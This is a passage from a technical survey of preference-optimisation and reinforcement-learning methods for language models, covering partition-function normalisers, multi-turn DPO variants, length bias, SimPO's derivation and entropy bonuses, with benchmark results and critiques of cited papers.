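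Part of the benefit of using the mean reward does not depend on the hidden penalty. Of all values of V, the mean reward gives the smallest average squared target. At β = 0.01 and a pass rate of 10%, that average is 900 with the mean reward and about 8,600 with the exact normaliser. In the first update of a round, when the policy still matches the one that wrote the responses, both choices move the policy in the same direction on average, but the exact normaliser makes the contributions from individual responses much larger and noisier.

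### Tests on competition maths

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. In each round, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems, and the program then made 16 updates from this batch, so most updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. The on-policy comparison generated a new, smaller batch for every update. The scores are average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American maths competition for school students, with 32 attempts per problem.

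| Method | Updates per batch | AIME average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 | 13.8% |
| On-policy gradient | 1 | 18.5% |
| Mean reward, β = 0.005 | 16 | 19.6% |
| Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 16 | 17.6% |
| Mean reward, β = 0.02 | 16 | 19.6% |

The mean-reward method clearly beat GRPO on the same schedule. It scored about one point higher than the on-policy gradient at two settings of β and lower at the third, so it roughly matched on-policy training. It was also about 4.5 times faster per token, because generating large batches is more efficient. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it scored up to 44.0%, compared with 32.2% for GRPO and 44.0% for GSPO, a more stable relative of GRPO.

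Training with the estimated partition function was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger β. This instability fits the analysis of small samples. The log-ratios also fell further during training with this method, as the theory predicts.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the chi-squared penalty. They used rewards of +1 and −1, which is equivalent to halving β on a 0/1 scale. With β this small, even the penalised update would in theory raise a 10% pass rate to almost 100% in one round. Real training took hundreds of rounds, so it stayed far from the theoretical solutions, and smaller, less noisy updates may explain most of the stability. The main comparisons show that the mean reward beats one noisy estimate, but they leave out REBEL, the group average and a learned V, so it may not be the best substitute.

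### A learned normaliser and its critics

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue for learning the normaliser with a small network whose input is the model's internal representation of the prompt. They say methods such as GRPO concentrate on one kind of solution, so to increase diversity they train the policy to match a whole distribution of good solutions. They report an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO on maths benchmarks.

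Once Zhu and colleagues include the reference policy, FlowRL's target distribution is proportional to π_ref exp(15r), which is the closed-form optimum of the usual KL-regularised objective with β = 1/15. FlowRL differs from GRPO in how strongly it holds the policy to the reference and in how it computes the updates, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the learned normaliser alone.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested the learned normaliser by replacing the network's output with random numbers. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the trained network. They conclude that a new network cannot learn a useful normaliser in the few hundred updates of this kind of training. They also attribute instability to the learned normaliser. In a public log of one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55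 of 421 steps, while in their own runs of GRPO and GFlowRL it never exceeded 6.2.

Random numbers could also do no harm because FlowRL rescales the rewards for each prompt to have a mean of zero. While the policy is still close to the reference, the value of log Z that best fits the regression is then about zero for every prompt, so the network has almost nothing to learn. The random numbers had a mean of 0.5, chosen to match the trained network's output, but the true log Z would be above 14 for a prompt that the model solves half the time. The network was therefore not approximating the normaliser, which hardly mattered because the responses were nearly on-policy.

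GFlowRL replaces the network with a group average like that of Bartoldson and colleagues, and limits the effect of responses with extreme errors. It scored 40.9% on the same benchmarks, but 37.0% without the limit, so most of its lead over FlowRL comes from the limit rather than the new normaliser. The stronger argument for removing the network is reliability. Liu and colleagues could not get FlowRL to converge on two large mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) or on a task with noisy rewards, whereas GFlowRL trained stably in all three cases.

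Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, keep the learned network but give it a different job. For a fixed policy π_θ and 0/1 rewards, they show that the best-fitting value satisfies

pass rate = β log Z_fit − β KL(π_old ‖ π_θ).

The last term stayed below 0.004 in training, so the network's output, multiplied by β, is close to the pass rate. Their paper calls this best fit the optimal partition function, but it is not the true one. With their β of 0.05 and a pass rate of 10%, the true β log Z is 0.885, while the network's output times β is about 0.1. The network learns the mean reward, which Moonshot AI computes by averaging.

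A predicted pass rate is useful because it is available before the model writes any solutions. The PACED-RL method uses it to pick problems that the model should solve about half the time, because the model learns most from these. Predicting the pass rates of all 40,000 problems takes about a tenth of a second, while a training step takes several minutes. On five maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.1% with PACED-RL, 36.5% with FlowRL and 37.2% with GRPO. Another method also reached 40.1%, but generated four times as many solutions to find suitable problems.

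The learned network again did worse than a group average as a normaliser. Kim and colleagues found that FlowRL learned faster and scored higher when they replaced the network with the average. Liu and colleagues report that a similar loss barely improved their model, so the benefit of the group average may depend on other details of training.

### Low and high errors

A normaliser that is too low can help, but one that is too high has a different effect. In the toy case with β = 1, the mean reward of 0.7 is below the correct value of 1.027. The target probabilities of A, B and C therefore add up to 1.387, and the policy cannot match all three because its probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The best fit is (0.226, 0.322, 0.453), which is more cautious than the optimum of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

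Now suppose V is 2. The target probabilities then add up to only 0.378. If the three responses were the only ones possible, the remaining 0.622 would go back to them. In a real model, it could go to responses that almost never appear in the data, as in the harmful cases of likelihood displacement.

An accurately estimated mean reward can't cause this kind of failure, because it is never greater than β log Z (by Jensen's inequality). A single constant for a batch can, because the same value can be too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones. An estimate of Z(x) from a few samples can also be too high or too low.

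Even a low normaliser helps only if the stated objective is too aggressive for the data, as it is with a tiny β and 16 samples per prompt. If a developer has chosen β carefully and wants the policy it implies, using the mean reward produces a different policy, which departs most from the intended one on the hardest prompts. A developer who wants extra caution on those prompts could instead raise β for them explicitly. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to the pass rate as a next step.

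## Long responses and several turns

DPO's normaliser cancels because both responses answer the same prompt and the derivation treats each response as a single choice. But a language model makes a choice at every token, and an agent also acts over several turns, calling tools or asking the user questions. The state at each choice is the prompt and everything written since, and the closed-form policy has a separate normaliser for every state. Two responses soon pass through different states, so it is not obvious that their normalisers still cancel.

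### A normaliser for every token

For ordinary text they do, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show. Write V(s) for β times the logarithm of the normaliser in state s. This is the best expected future reward, minus the KL penalty, that a policy can achieve from s. If token a leads from state s to state s′, the optimal policy satisfies

β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

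Adding these equations over a whole response removes almost every V, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last V is zero, since nothing follows the end of the response. Only the first is left:

total reward = V(s₀) + β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

V(s₀) is the familiar β log Z(x), and it cancels when two responses share a prompt, even if their lengths differ.

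In the earlier example, an opening leads equally often to a good answer (reward 2) or a bad one (reward 0), and is worth 1.434 when β = 1. If the reference policy is just as likely to choose a safe opening, which always leads to a reward of 1, then V is 1 after the safe opening and 1.240 at the start. The log-ratios for the good answer are 1.434 − 1.240 = 0.194 for the opening and 2 − 1.434 = 0.566 for the rest, or 0.760 in total. For the safe answer, the total is −0.240. The two totals differ by 1, the same as the difference in reward.

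DPO therefore gives each token an implicit reward, which measures how much that token raises the response's expected reward. To illustrate this, Rafailov and colleagues inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. A DPO-trained model gave low implicit rewards to the wrong words and left the others about the same, although its training labels covered only whole summaries. The example is promising, but they did not measure how often DPO-trained models identify errors this way.

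The token-level view does not solve the coverage problem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that DPO's error can depend on how well the data cover individual states and actions, a much weaker requirement than covering whole sequences. This helps when different sequences lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach one position by many routes. In text, the last state contains the entire response, so covering the states still requires covering whole responses.

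### Replies that the model does not choose

The cancellation also requires each action to determine the next state. A user's reply breaks this condition. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show that the total reward then contains an extra term,

C = Σ [V(next state) − average V over the possible next states],

which measures how lucky the agent was with the replies it received. C differs between two conversations from the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel.

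Suppose an agent can answer immediately, for a reward of 1, or first ask the user a question. One user in four gives a useful reply, which leads to a reward of 5, and the other replies lead to a reward of 0. The average reward for asking is 1.25, so with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.25, or 1.28. But when conversations with a question are compared with an immediate answer, they win 98.2% of the time if the reply is useful and 26.9% of the time otherwise, which averages 44.7%. DPO fits this average, so even with unlimited data it lowers the odds of asking, multiplying them by 0.81. RLHF can avoid this error because its reward model scores each conversation with the reply included, and policy training then averages over replies.

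Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems with a code interpreter, where the code normally determines the output and C is zero. Their loss sums the log-ratios of the model's tokens and leaves out the interpreter's. Over several rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 6.4 percentage points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on the harder MATH benchmark, reaching 51.2%. These gains are over supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much an unpredictable tool would hurt performance.

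For unpredictable replies, they suggest training a second network to estimate V, computing C from that estimate, and subtracting C's contribution from each comparison. They leave this for future work and note that it would make DPO less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also uses value functions, but defines them by preferences between conversations instead of by a reward. The policy improves by learning to produce conversations that are preferred to those of its current version, while staying close to the reference policy.

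### One normaliser for all states

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty so that there is only one normaliser. Their method, DMPO, works with the state-action occupancy d^π(s,a), the share of its steps that an agent with policy π spends taking action a in state s. Later steps count for less, by a factor of γ per step. The new objective is

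E[r(s,a)] − β KL(d^π ‖ d^ref),

where the average runs over d^π, and d^ref is the occupancy of the reference policy. The algebra behind the usual closed form now gives

d\*(s,a) = d^ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z.

Z normalizes the occupancies over all state-action pairs, so it is the same for every pair. The reward of each step is β log(d\*/d^ref) + β log Z.

A trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, has a total reward of Σ γ^t r. This total includes the normaliser term β log Z multiplied by (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), where T is the number of steps. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 4.10 for five steps and 6.51 for ten, so subtracting one total from the other leaves 2.41 β log Z. DMPO divides each total by its own factor before comparing them, so each total contains β log Z exactly once and the term cancels.

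The occupancies themselves are unknown, because they depend on how the environment responds. But the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and drop out of the ratio d^π/d^ref, which leaves only the policy's log-ratios up to that step. The final loss is DPO's with a weight on each step:

φ(t,T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T).

With γ = 0.5 and five steps, the weights are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. In DPO they are all 1.

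### Whether the normalisation follows from the objective

Nothing in the new objective requires dividing by length. The division changes the Bradley-Terry model, which now assumes that people compare average reward per step instead of total reward. These can disagree. Leaving aside discounting, five steps with a reward of 1 each have a higher average than ten steps with 0.9 each, but a lower total. Shi and colleagues introduce the division in order to cancel Z and then present the cancellation as a theoretical explanation of why length normalisation works. As an argument about human choices, this is circular. (SimPO also normalises for length, but by averaging over tokens, which produces different weights.)

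*SDPO* (2025) also calls the normalisation a heuristic and says that DMPO counts γ twice. The second claim seems mistaken, since γ cancels from the ratio of occupancies and enters the loss only once. SDPO avoids the normalisation by comparing segments with equal numbers of turns, but it has to discard the remaining turns. Unequal lengths are common in practice. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), for example, the preferred and rejected versions of a tool-using dialogue always differ in length.

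A deeper problem is that often no policy can produce the occupancy d\*. In a two-step task where only the second step earns a reward, of 1, the formula with β = 1 and no discounting makes the second step e times as common as the first, yet every trajectory contains one of each. The same problem arises with unpredictable users, because the formula makes their useful replies more common, which no agent can bring about. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the closed form may be unattainable and describe DMPO as a good approximation. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) allows only occupancies that some policy can produce, but its loss contains the reference policy's occupancies, which are hard to compute.

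In a deterministic environment, DMPO also solves a problem that doesn't arise with the ordinary KL penalty, because the normalisers of the separate states already cancel along each trajectory, whatever its length. They also cancel with discounting, provided the objective discounts the penalty at the same rate as the reward.

### Results on simulated tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on text simulations of online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). They used expert trajectories as the preferred examples and the model's own attempts, including those that degenerated into repetition, as the rejected ones. The table gives average rewards, and "new" marks tasks unlike those in training.

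| Task | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO outperformed DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by small margins, but the largest difference favoured DPO. In another test, DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's stayed steady.

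This steadiness may come from DMPO's step weights rather than from cancelling the normaliser. DMPO gives little weight to late steps, where a failing agent tends to repeat itself, and Shi and colleagues credit this for its resistance to noise. The best γ was smaller with noisy data than with clean data, which fits that explanation. A version of DPO with the same step weights but no occupancy argument would have the same loss, so the experiments cannot confirm the theory behind DMPO.

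### Comparing responses piece by piece

Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) applies the Bradley-Terry model to prefixes, the unfinished beginnings of a response. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, cut both responses into the same number of pieces. Write g_i for the implicit reward of the preferred response's i-th piece minus that of the rejected one's. The two losses for a pair are

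DPO: −log σ(Σ g_i)  ADPO: −Σ log σ(g_i).

With gaps of 4 and −2, DPO's loss is only 0.127, because the large gap offsets the negative one. ADPO's loss is 2.145, so it still pushes the model to correct the second piece.

Oi and colleagues say that ADPO preserves DPO's theoretical foundations, but it makes a different assumption about how people choose. Its formula gives the probability that one response wins every one of a series of independent comparisons, whereas the annotator made only one comparison. If there are two pieces and both gaps are zero, each response wins both comparisons with probability 1/4. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that each response wins one, which matches no possible label.

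The way ADPO removes the normaliser is also a problem. There is one normaliser for every prefix, and ADPO subtracts β times its logarithm from the reward of the next piece. This can change which response has the higher total reward, because the two responses have different prefixes. A similar shift is harmless in DPO because both responses share the prompt. In ADPO, the optimal policy stays the same only if the reward of each piece already reflects what that piece makes likely later, as V does in the token-level derivation.

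ADPO nevertheless beat DPO on both maths benchmarks with all four models tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters. They were trained on GSM8K with each response cut into 256 pieces. With Llama 3 8B, for example, ADPO scored 68.1% on GSM8K and DPO scored 64.4%. Cutting responses into only two pieces brought little or no gain on GSM8K. In chat training, ADPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 45.8%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO, but this was with the best of several ways of cutting the responses. With 256 pieces, as in the maths tests, ADPO's rate was 44.6%, almost the same as SimPO's.

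ADPO may also do better simply because its updates stay large for longer. If each of 256 pieces has a gap of 0.1, the total gap is 25.6 and DPO's updates have practically stopped, while ADPO still gives every piece a weight of 0.475, close to the initial 0.5. ADPO did better at all three values of β tested, from 0.5 to 1.5, but DPO might need a far smaller β to keep its updates as large as ADPO's.

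### Answers that grow longer

ADPO's answers were usually somewhat longer than DPO's, and on MATH the average length of the Gemma model's answers more than doubled. DPO already lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which preferred responses were only 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones. The model's answers were on average twice as long as those in the data.

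The researchers traced this to the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the datasets, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. This is a coverage failure, since few responses in the datasets were long enough to correct the error. Rafailov and colleagues saw a related effect when they searched for the most likely response under a DPO-trained model. Keeping five candidates at each step raised win rates by 10–15%, but keeping more made the answers much longer and worse.

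Park and colleagues' correction subtracts α|y| from the reward in the objective, where |y| is the number of tokens. The usual derivation still holds exactly, and the only change to the DPO loss is an extra α(|y_w| − |y_l|) in the predicted reward gap. With α = 0.01, a pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.269 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, and rises to 0.731 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Unlike DMPO's normalisation, this correction follows from a stated goal and does not change the model of human choices.

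The penalty brought answer lengths close to the fine-tuned starting model's without significantly changing win rates, as judged by GPT-4, at the same β. Raising β also shortens answers, but at equal length the penalised models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries. On dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The penalised model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

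Other fixes change how the loss counts tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of a response's extra length on its likelihood, and reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SamPO, which samples tokens so that the two responses contribute more evenly. It also describes a method that adds explicit length instructions to the training prompts, so that users can ask for the length they want. A fixed penalty, by contrast, favours brevity even when a question needs a long answer.

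## Maximum-entropy objectives without a reference model

Some methods do without a reference policy. They reward the policy for staying random, with the objective

J_ent(π) = E[r(x,y)] + α H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x).

The entropy H is zero for a policy that always returns the same response and highest for one that gives every response the same probability. The coefficient α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Researchers had long used such objectives to train simulated robots and game players, where randomness helps a learner discover better actions. For language models, the idea appears in the offline loss SimPO and in entropy bonuses for reinforcement learning.

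### Entropy as a penalty with a uniform reference

Suppose a prompt has N possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log N − H(π),

so J_ent is the KL-regularised objective with β = α, plus the constant α log N. The optimal policy is the usual closed form without π_ref:

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/α).

In the original toy case with α = 1, this gives (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), the same distribution that explicit preference optimisation aims for.

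A uniform reference does no harm when there are three sensible responses, but almost all possible token strings are gibberish. Suppose that, of the roughly 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, 10^100 are good answers with a reward of 1 and the rest are gibberish with a reward of 0. The optimal policy then splits its probability equally between good answers and gibberish when α = 1/log(10^370), or about 0.0012. It almost never writes gibberish at α = 0.0011 and almost always does at α = 0.0013. A trained reference policy prevents this because it already gives gibberish almost no probability.

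### Deriving the SimPO loss

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO in *SimPO* (2024). Its loss is

L_SimPO = −E[log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )],

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token and asks the preferred response to win by a margin γ.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of this loss from the maximum-entropy objective. Solving the closed form for the reward gives r = α log π* + α log Z(x). The normaliser cancels between two responses to one prompt, as in DPO, and putting π_θ in place of π* gives

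−E[log σ( α log π_θ(y_w|x) − α log π_θ(y_l|x) )].

This is DPO with a uniform reference, and it has the same guarantees under the same assumptions. But the loss developers use also includes length normalisation and a margin. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that both are empirical additions that do not follow from the derivation, so their theory justifies the loss only without them.

*AlphaDPO* (2024) presents the margin as a consequence of a uniform reference. But a single uniform distribution gives both responses the same probability per token, so the difference is zero and there is no margin. The proof instead uses uniform distributions over separate parts of the vocabulary for the preferred and rejected responses. Constructing such a reference would require knowing in advance which response the annotator would prefer.

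The margin also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have equal scores and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 26.9% chance of being preferred over the other, but these chances should add up to 100%.

DPO's loss already includes a margin, because it subtracts the reference policy's fixed log-ratio for each pair from the trained policy's. This may explain why SimPO's additions, length normalisation and a target margin, do little for DPO. *SimPO* reports that neither improved DPO consistently, and that normalisation helped significantly in only one setting, where the training data had a strong length bias.

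### What length normalisation leaves behind

Çağatan and Akgün describe length normalisation as scaling α by the length of the response. They do not carry this change through the derivation, but the calculation is short. Let α(y) = β/|y|, so that for one prompt the objective is

Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − α(y) log π(y)].

Add a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. The optimal policy then satisfies

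r(y) = α(y) log π(y) + α(y) + λ.

The multiplier λ plays the part of the normaliser and cancels between two responses. The middle term does not:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = α(y_w) log π(y_w) − α(y_l) log π(y_l) + [α(y_w) − α(y_l)].

SimPO keeps the first two terms on the right and drops the bracket, which equals β(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). The bracket would be zero if α were constant.

With β = 2 and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the dropped term is only 0.01 in size, but small errors in the average log-probability per token add up over a whole response. If these two responses are equally good and are the only ones possible, the optimum of the length-normalised objective gives the shorter one a probability of 0.450 and the longer one 0.550. SimPO without a margin, trained on unlimited labels that split evenly, gives them 0.618 and 0.382. These probabilities are the same for any β and any two lengths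 in the ratio of one to two.

A fixed margin cannot make up for the missing term, because the term changes sign depending on which response is longer. The term is also much smaller than the margins of 0.25 to 2 that Çağatan and Akgün tested.

Length normalisation is still useful because it removes a bias towards the longest responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 99.998% of all strings up to a given length have exactly that length. If every response earned the same reward, the plain maximum-entropy policy would nearly always produce responses of the maximum length. The normalised objective would instead produce strings averaging about 3.7 tokens, so the reward has to counteract a bias towards very short responses.

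### The same objective in online training

If SimPO works offline, the objective behind it might also work online. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In each run, the policy wrote summaries, a reward model scored them, and the training program added either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus to the score. Both kinds of run used the same optimiser. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

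The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the entropy runs over-optimised at every scale, whatever the weight of the bonus, while KL-constrained training stayed stable. Lower rates helped some models:

| Model | Learning rate | Result with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, and better than the supervised baseline |
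| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Over-optimised, and never better than the baseline |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

The entropy bonus contributed little to the 1B model's success, since a run with an entropy weight of zero did about as well. The low learning rate probably kept the policy from moving far enough to exploit the reward model. Across runs, the entropy bonus shrank over time when training was stable and grew when the policy over-optimised.

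Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the entropy bonus's lack of a restoring force. Both methods reward responses that are unlikely under the current policy, but the KL penalty also penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. Suppose a strange token has a probability of 0.01 under the current policy and 10⁻⁶ under the reference policy. With a weight of β per token, the KL penalty subtracts 9.2β from the reward, which discourages the policy from drifting towards such tokens, while the entropy bonus adds 4.6β, which encourages the drift.

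Two further tests support this account. The KL divergence between successive versions of the 2.8B policy kept growing even when the researchers restricted each update very tightly, so large individual updates were not the main cause. They also reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalised entropy. This stabilised the 1B model at the higher learning rate, with win rates close to those of KL-constrained training, but no setting worked for the 2.8B model.

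The study covers more than 40 configurations but uses only one random seed for each, so it is unclear why the middle-sized model did worst. The entropy bonus was also weighted less heavily than the KL penalty. Its largest weight, 0.5, comes to 0.01 per token for a 50-token summary, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. This difference is unlikely to explain the instability, because a stronger bonus would still lack a restoring force.

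### Why SimPO can work offline

Offline training raises the probability only of responses in the dataset, so the policy cannot gain reward by generating strange ones. Çağatan and Akgün add that SimPO's fixed margin may do much of what the reference policy does in DPO. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference policy's log-ratio between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, which suggests that a constant could replace that log-ratio.

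However, they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. Yang and colleagues measured large differences between pairs on Llama 3 8B Instruct. A single margin can match the average but not this variation.

SimPO can also be unstable. On the summarisation task, Pythia 1B over-optimised with every margin at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷, so its offline success seems to depend on small updates as well as on the fixed dataset.

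### Why developers add entropy bonuses

When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers often leave out the KL penalty and worry more about losing variety in the model's outputs. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. Rewarding an already likely token concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. A good starting model usually gives high probability to tokens that lead to correct answers, so most rewards concentrate the distribution further.

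Losing entropy can stop a policy from learning. Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that the gradient of the expected reward is never larger than twice the policy's entropy, if each token has its own adjustable score in every context. A policy with almost no entropy therefore hardly changes, even if its answers are wrong. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with higher entropy during training tended to reach higher accuracy, and that entropy during training was more informative than entropy at the end.

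This seems to contradict the Pythia results, where training got worse as entropy rose. The type of reward may explain the difference. A program that checks answers gives no credit for a strange wrong answer, but a learned reward model might.

### Leaks into the vocabulary

Adding an entropy bonus at every token, the obvious remedy for falling entropy, can reward a model much more for spreading probability over nonsense than over good alternatives. An even split between two sensible tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a uniform distribution over the 152,064 tokens of the Qwen2.5 vocabulary has an entropy of 11.93. If a model assigns all its probability to one token, moving 1% to a single alternative raises the entropy from 0 to 0.056, while spreading that 1% evenly over 150,000 tokens raises it to 0.175.

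*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that, on average, fewer than five tokens in this vocabulary had a probability above 10⁻⁶. It proves that a factor in the entropy gradient, 1 + log π, has a large magnitude for nearly all the other tokens. Like the argument about rejected responses in DPO, this overstates the pressure on rare tokens, because changing the parameters barely moves a tiny probability. The paper acknowledges that its measure leaves out this effect.

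With one adjustable score per token, the entropy bonus pushes a token's score by −π(log π + H), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ when H is 0.5. The push grows as the token becomes more likely. Unlikely tokens can therefore gain probability slowly at first and then faster, which would explain why entropy sometimes rises sharply after many stable steps.

Leaks do more harm in long responses. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, reason that if the model picks an invalid token with probability ε at each step, a chain of T tokens remains valid with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 2% for 4,000. The formula is pessimistic, since a model can sometimes recover from an invalid token.

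Shen derives a bound on how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus falls short of the best reward. One term of the bound is α log(N/G), where N is the number of possible responses and G the number of optimal ones. In the earlier example of 100-token strings, log(N/G) is 852. At α = 0.002, the weight Shen used for the ordinary bonus in one experiment, the term is 1.7, more than the reward for a correct answer. The bound then guarantees nothing, although real training may still succeed because it stops long before reaching the optimum.

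### Experiments with the ordinary bonus

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.005. Entropy exploded at step 40, which did not happen with a weight of 0.001. In the example they examined from the exploded run, the distribution over the first token was nearly uniform and the answer was mostly meaningless.

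Huang and colleagues tested the role of length most directly, by varying the maximum response length for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark and on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Entropy weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown. On MATH, every weight reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, where the model lost nearly all of its accuracy.

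Small weights did much less damage. In the main comparison, a weight of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on Countdown, and it slightly improved a 7-billion-parameter model on both. A carefully chosen bonus therefore usually has a negligible effect, and severe failures come from weights several times too large. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without a bonus.

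An entropy bonus is more useful when there are many good actions. Shen built an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

### Limiting the bonus to likely tokens

If the problem is that the entropy bonus spreads probability to implausible tokens, the bonus should count only tokens that are already plausible under the model. Trust-region entropy (TRE), introduced by Huang and colleagues, selects either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set with a total probability of at least 99%. It rescales the probabilities in this set to sum to one and rewards only their entropy, so the bonus does not reward moving probability to tokens outside the set.

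SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, also measures entropy over only a set of likely tokens, and only at the positions in a response where entropy is highest. These positions often hold words such as "Then" that determine the direction of an argument. SIREN penalises departures from the model's initial entropy in either direction rather than rewarding higher entropy, which removes the incentive behind an entropy explosion. *PAEC* (2026) argues that ignoring the other positions may discard useful information.

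Shen's method, AEnt, leaves out the least likely tokens and adjusts the weight of the bonus to keep entropy within a chosen range. The table shows average accuracy on maths problems for the methods, for training without a bonus, and for training with an ordinary bonus.

| Method | Model | Benchmarks | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRE (99% set) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
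| TRE (99% set) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| SIREN | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Six | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| AEnt | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Six | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

All the restricted bonuses beat the ordinary one, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. SIREN's advantage looks larger when the model gives 32 answers and only the most common one is scored. By that measure, SIREN scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME competition, against 36.7% for the best alternatives, but this is a difference of two problems out of 30. Shen chooses each method's best checkpoint by its results on the same benchmarks used for the comparison, which probably makes all of those scores somewhat too high.

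TRE offers the clearest evidence that unlikely tokens cause the harm. Raising its threshold from 99% to 99.9% admits more of these tokens, and it lowered Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%. AEnt fits this explanation less well because its main setting, as Shen defines the method, removes only a third of the vocabulary. That leaves about 100,000 tokens and reduces the maximum entropy from 11.9 to 11.5. AEnt's gains may have another cause. Its adjustable weight isn't an obvious one, since a constant weight gave similar scores in a separate test, and adjusting the weight mainly kept responses from growing longer.

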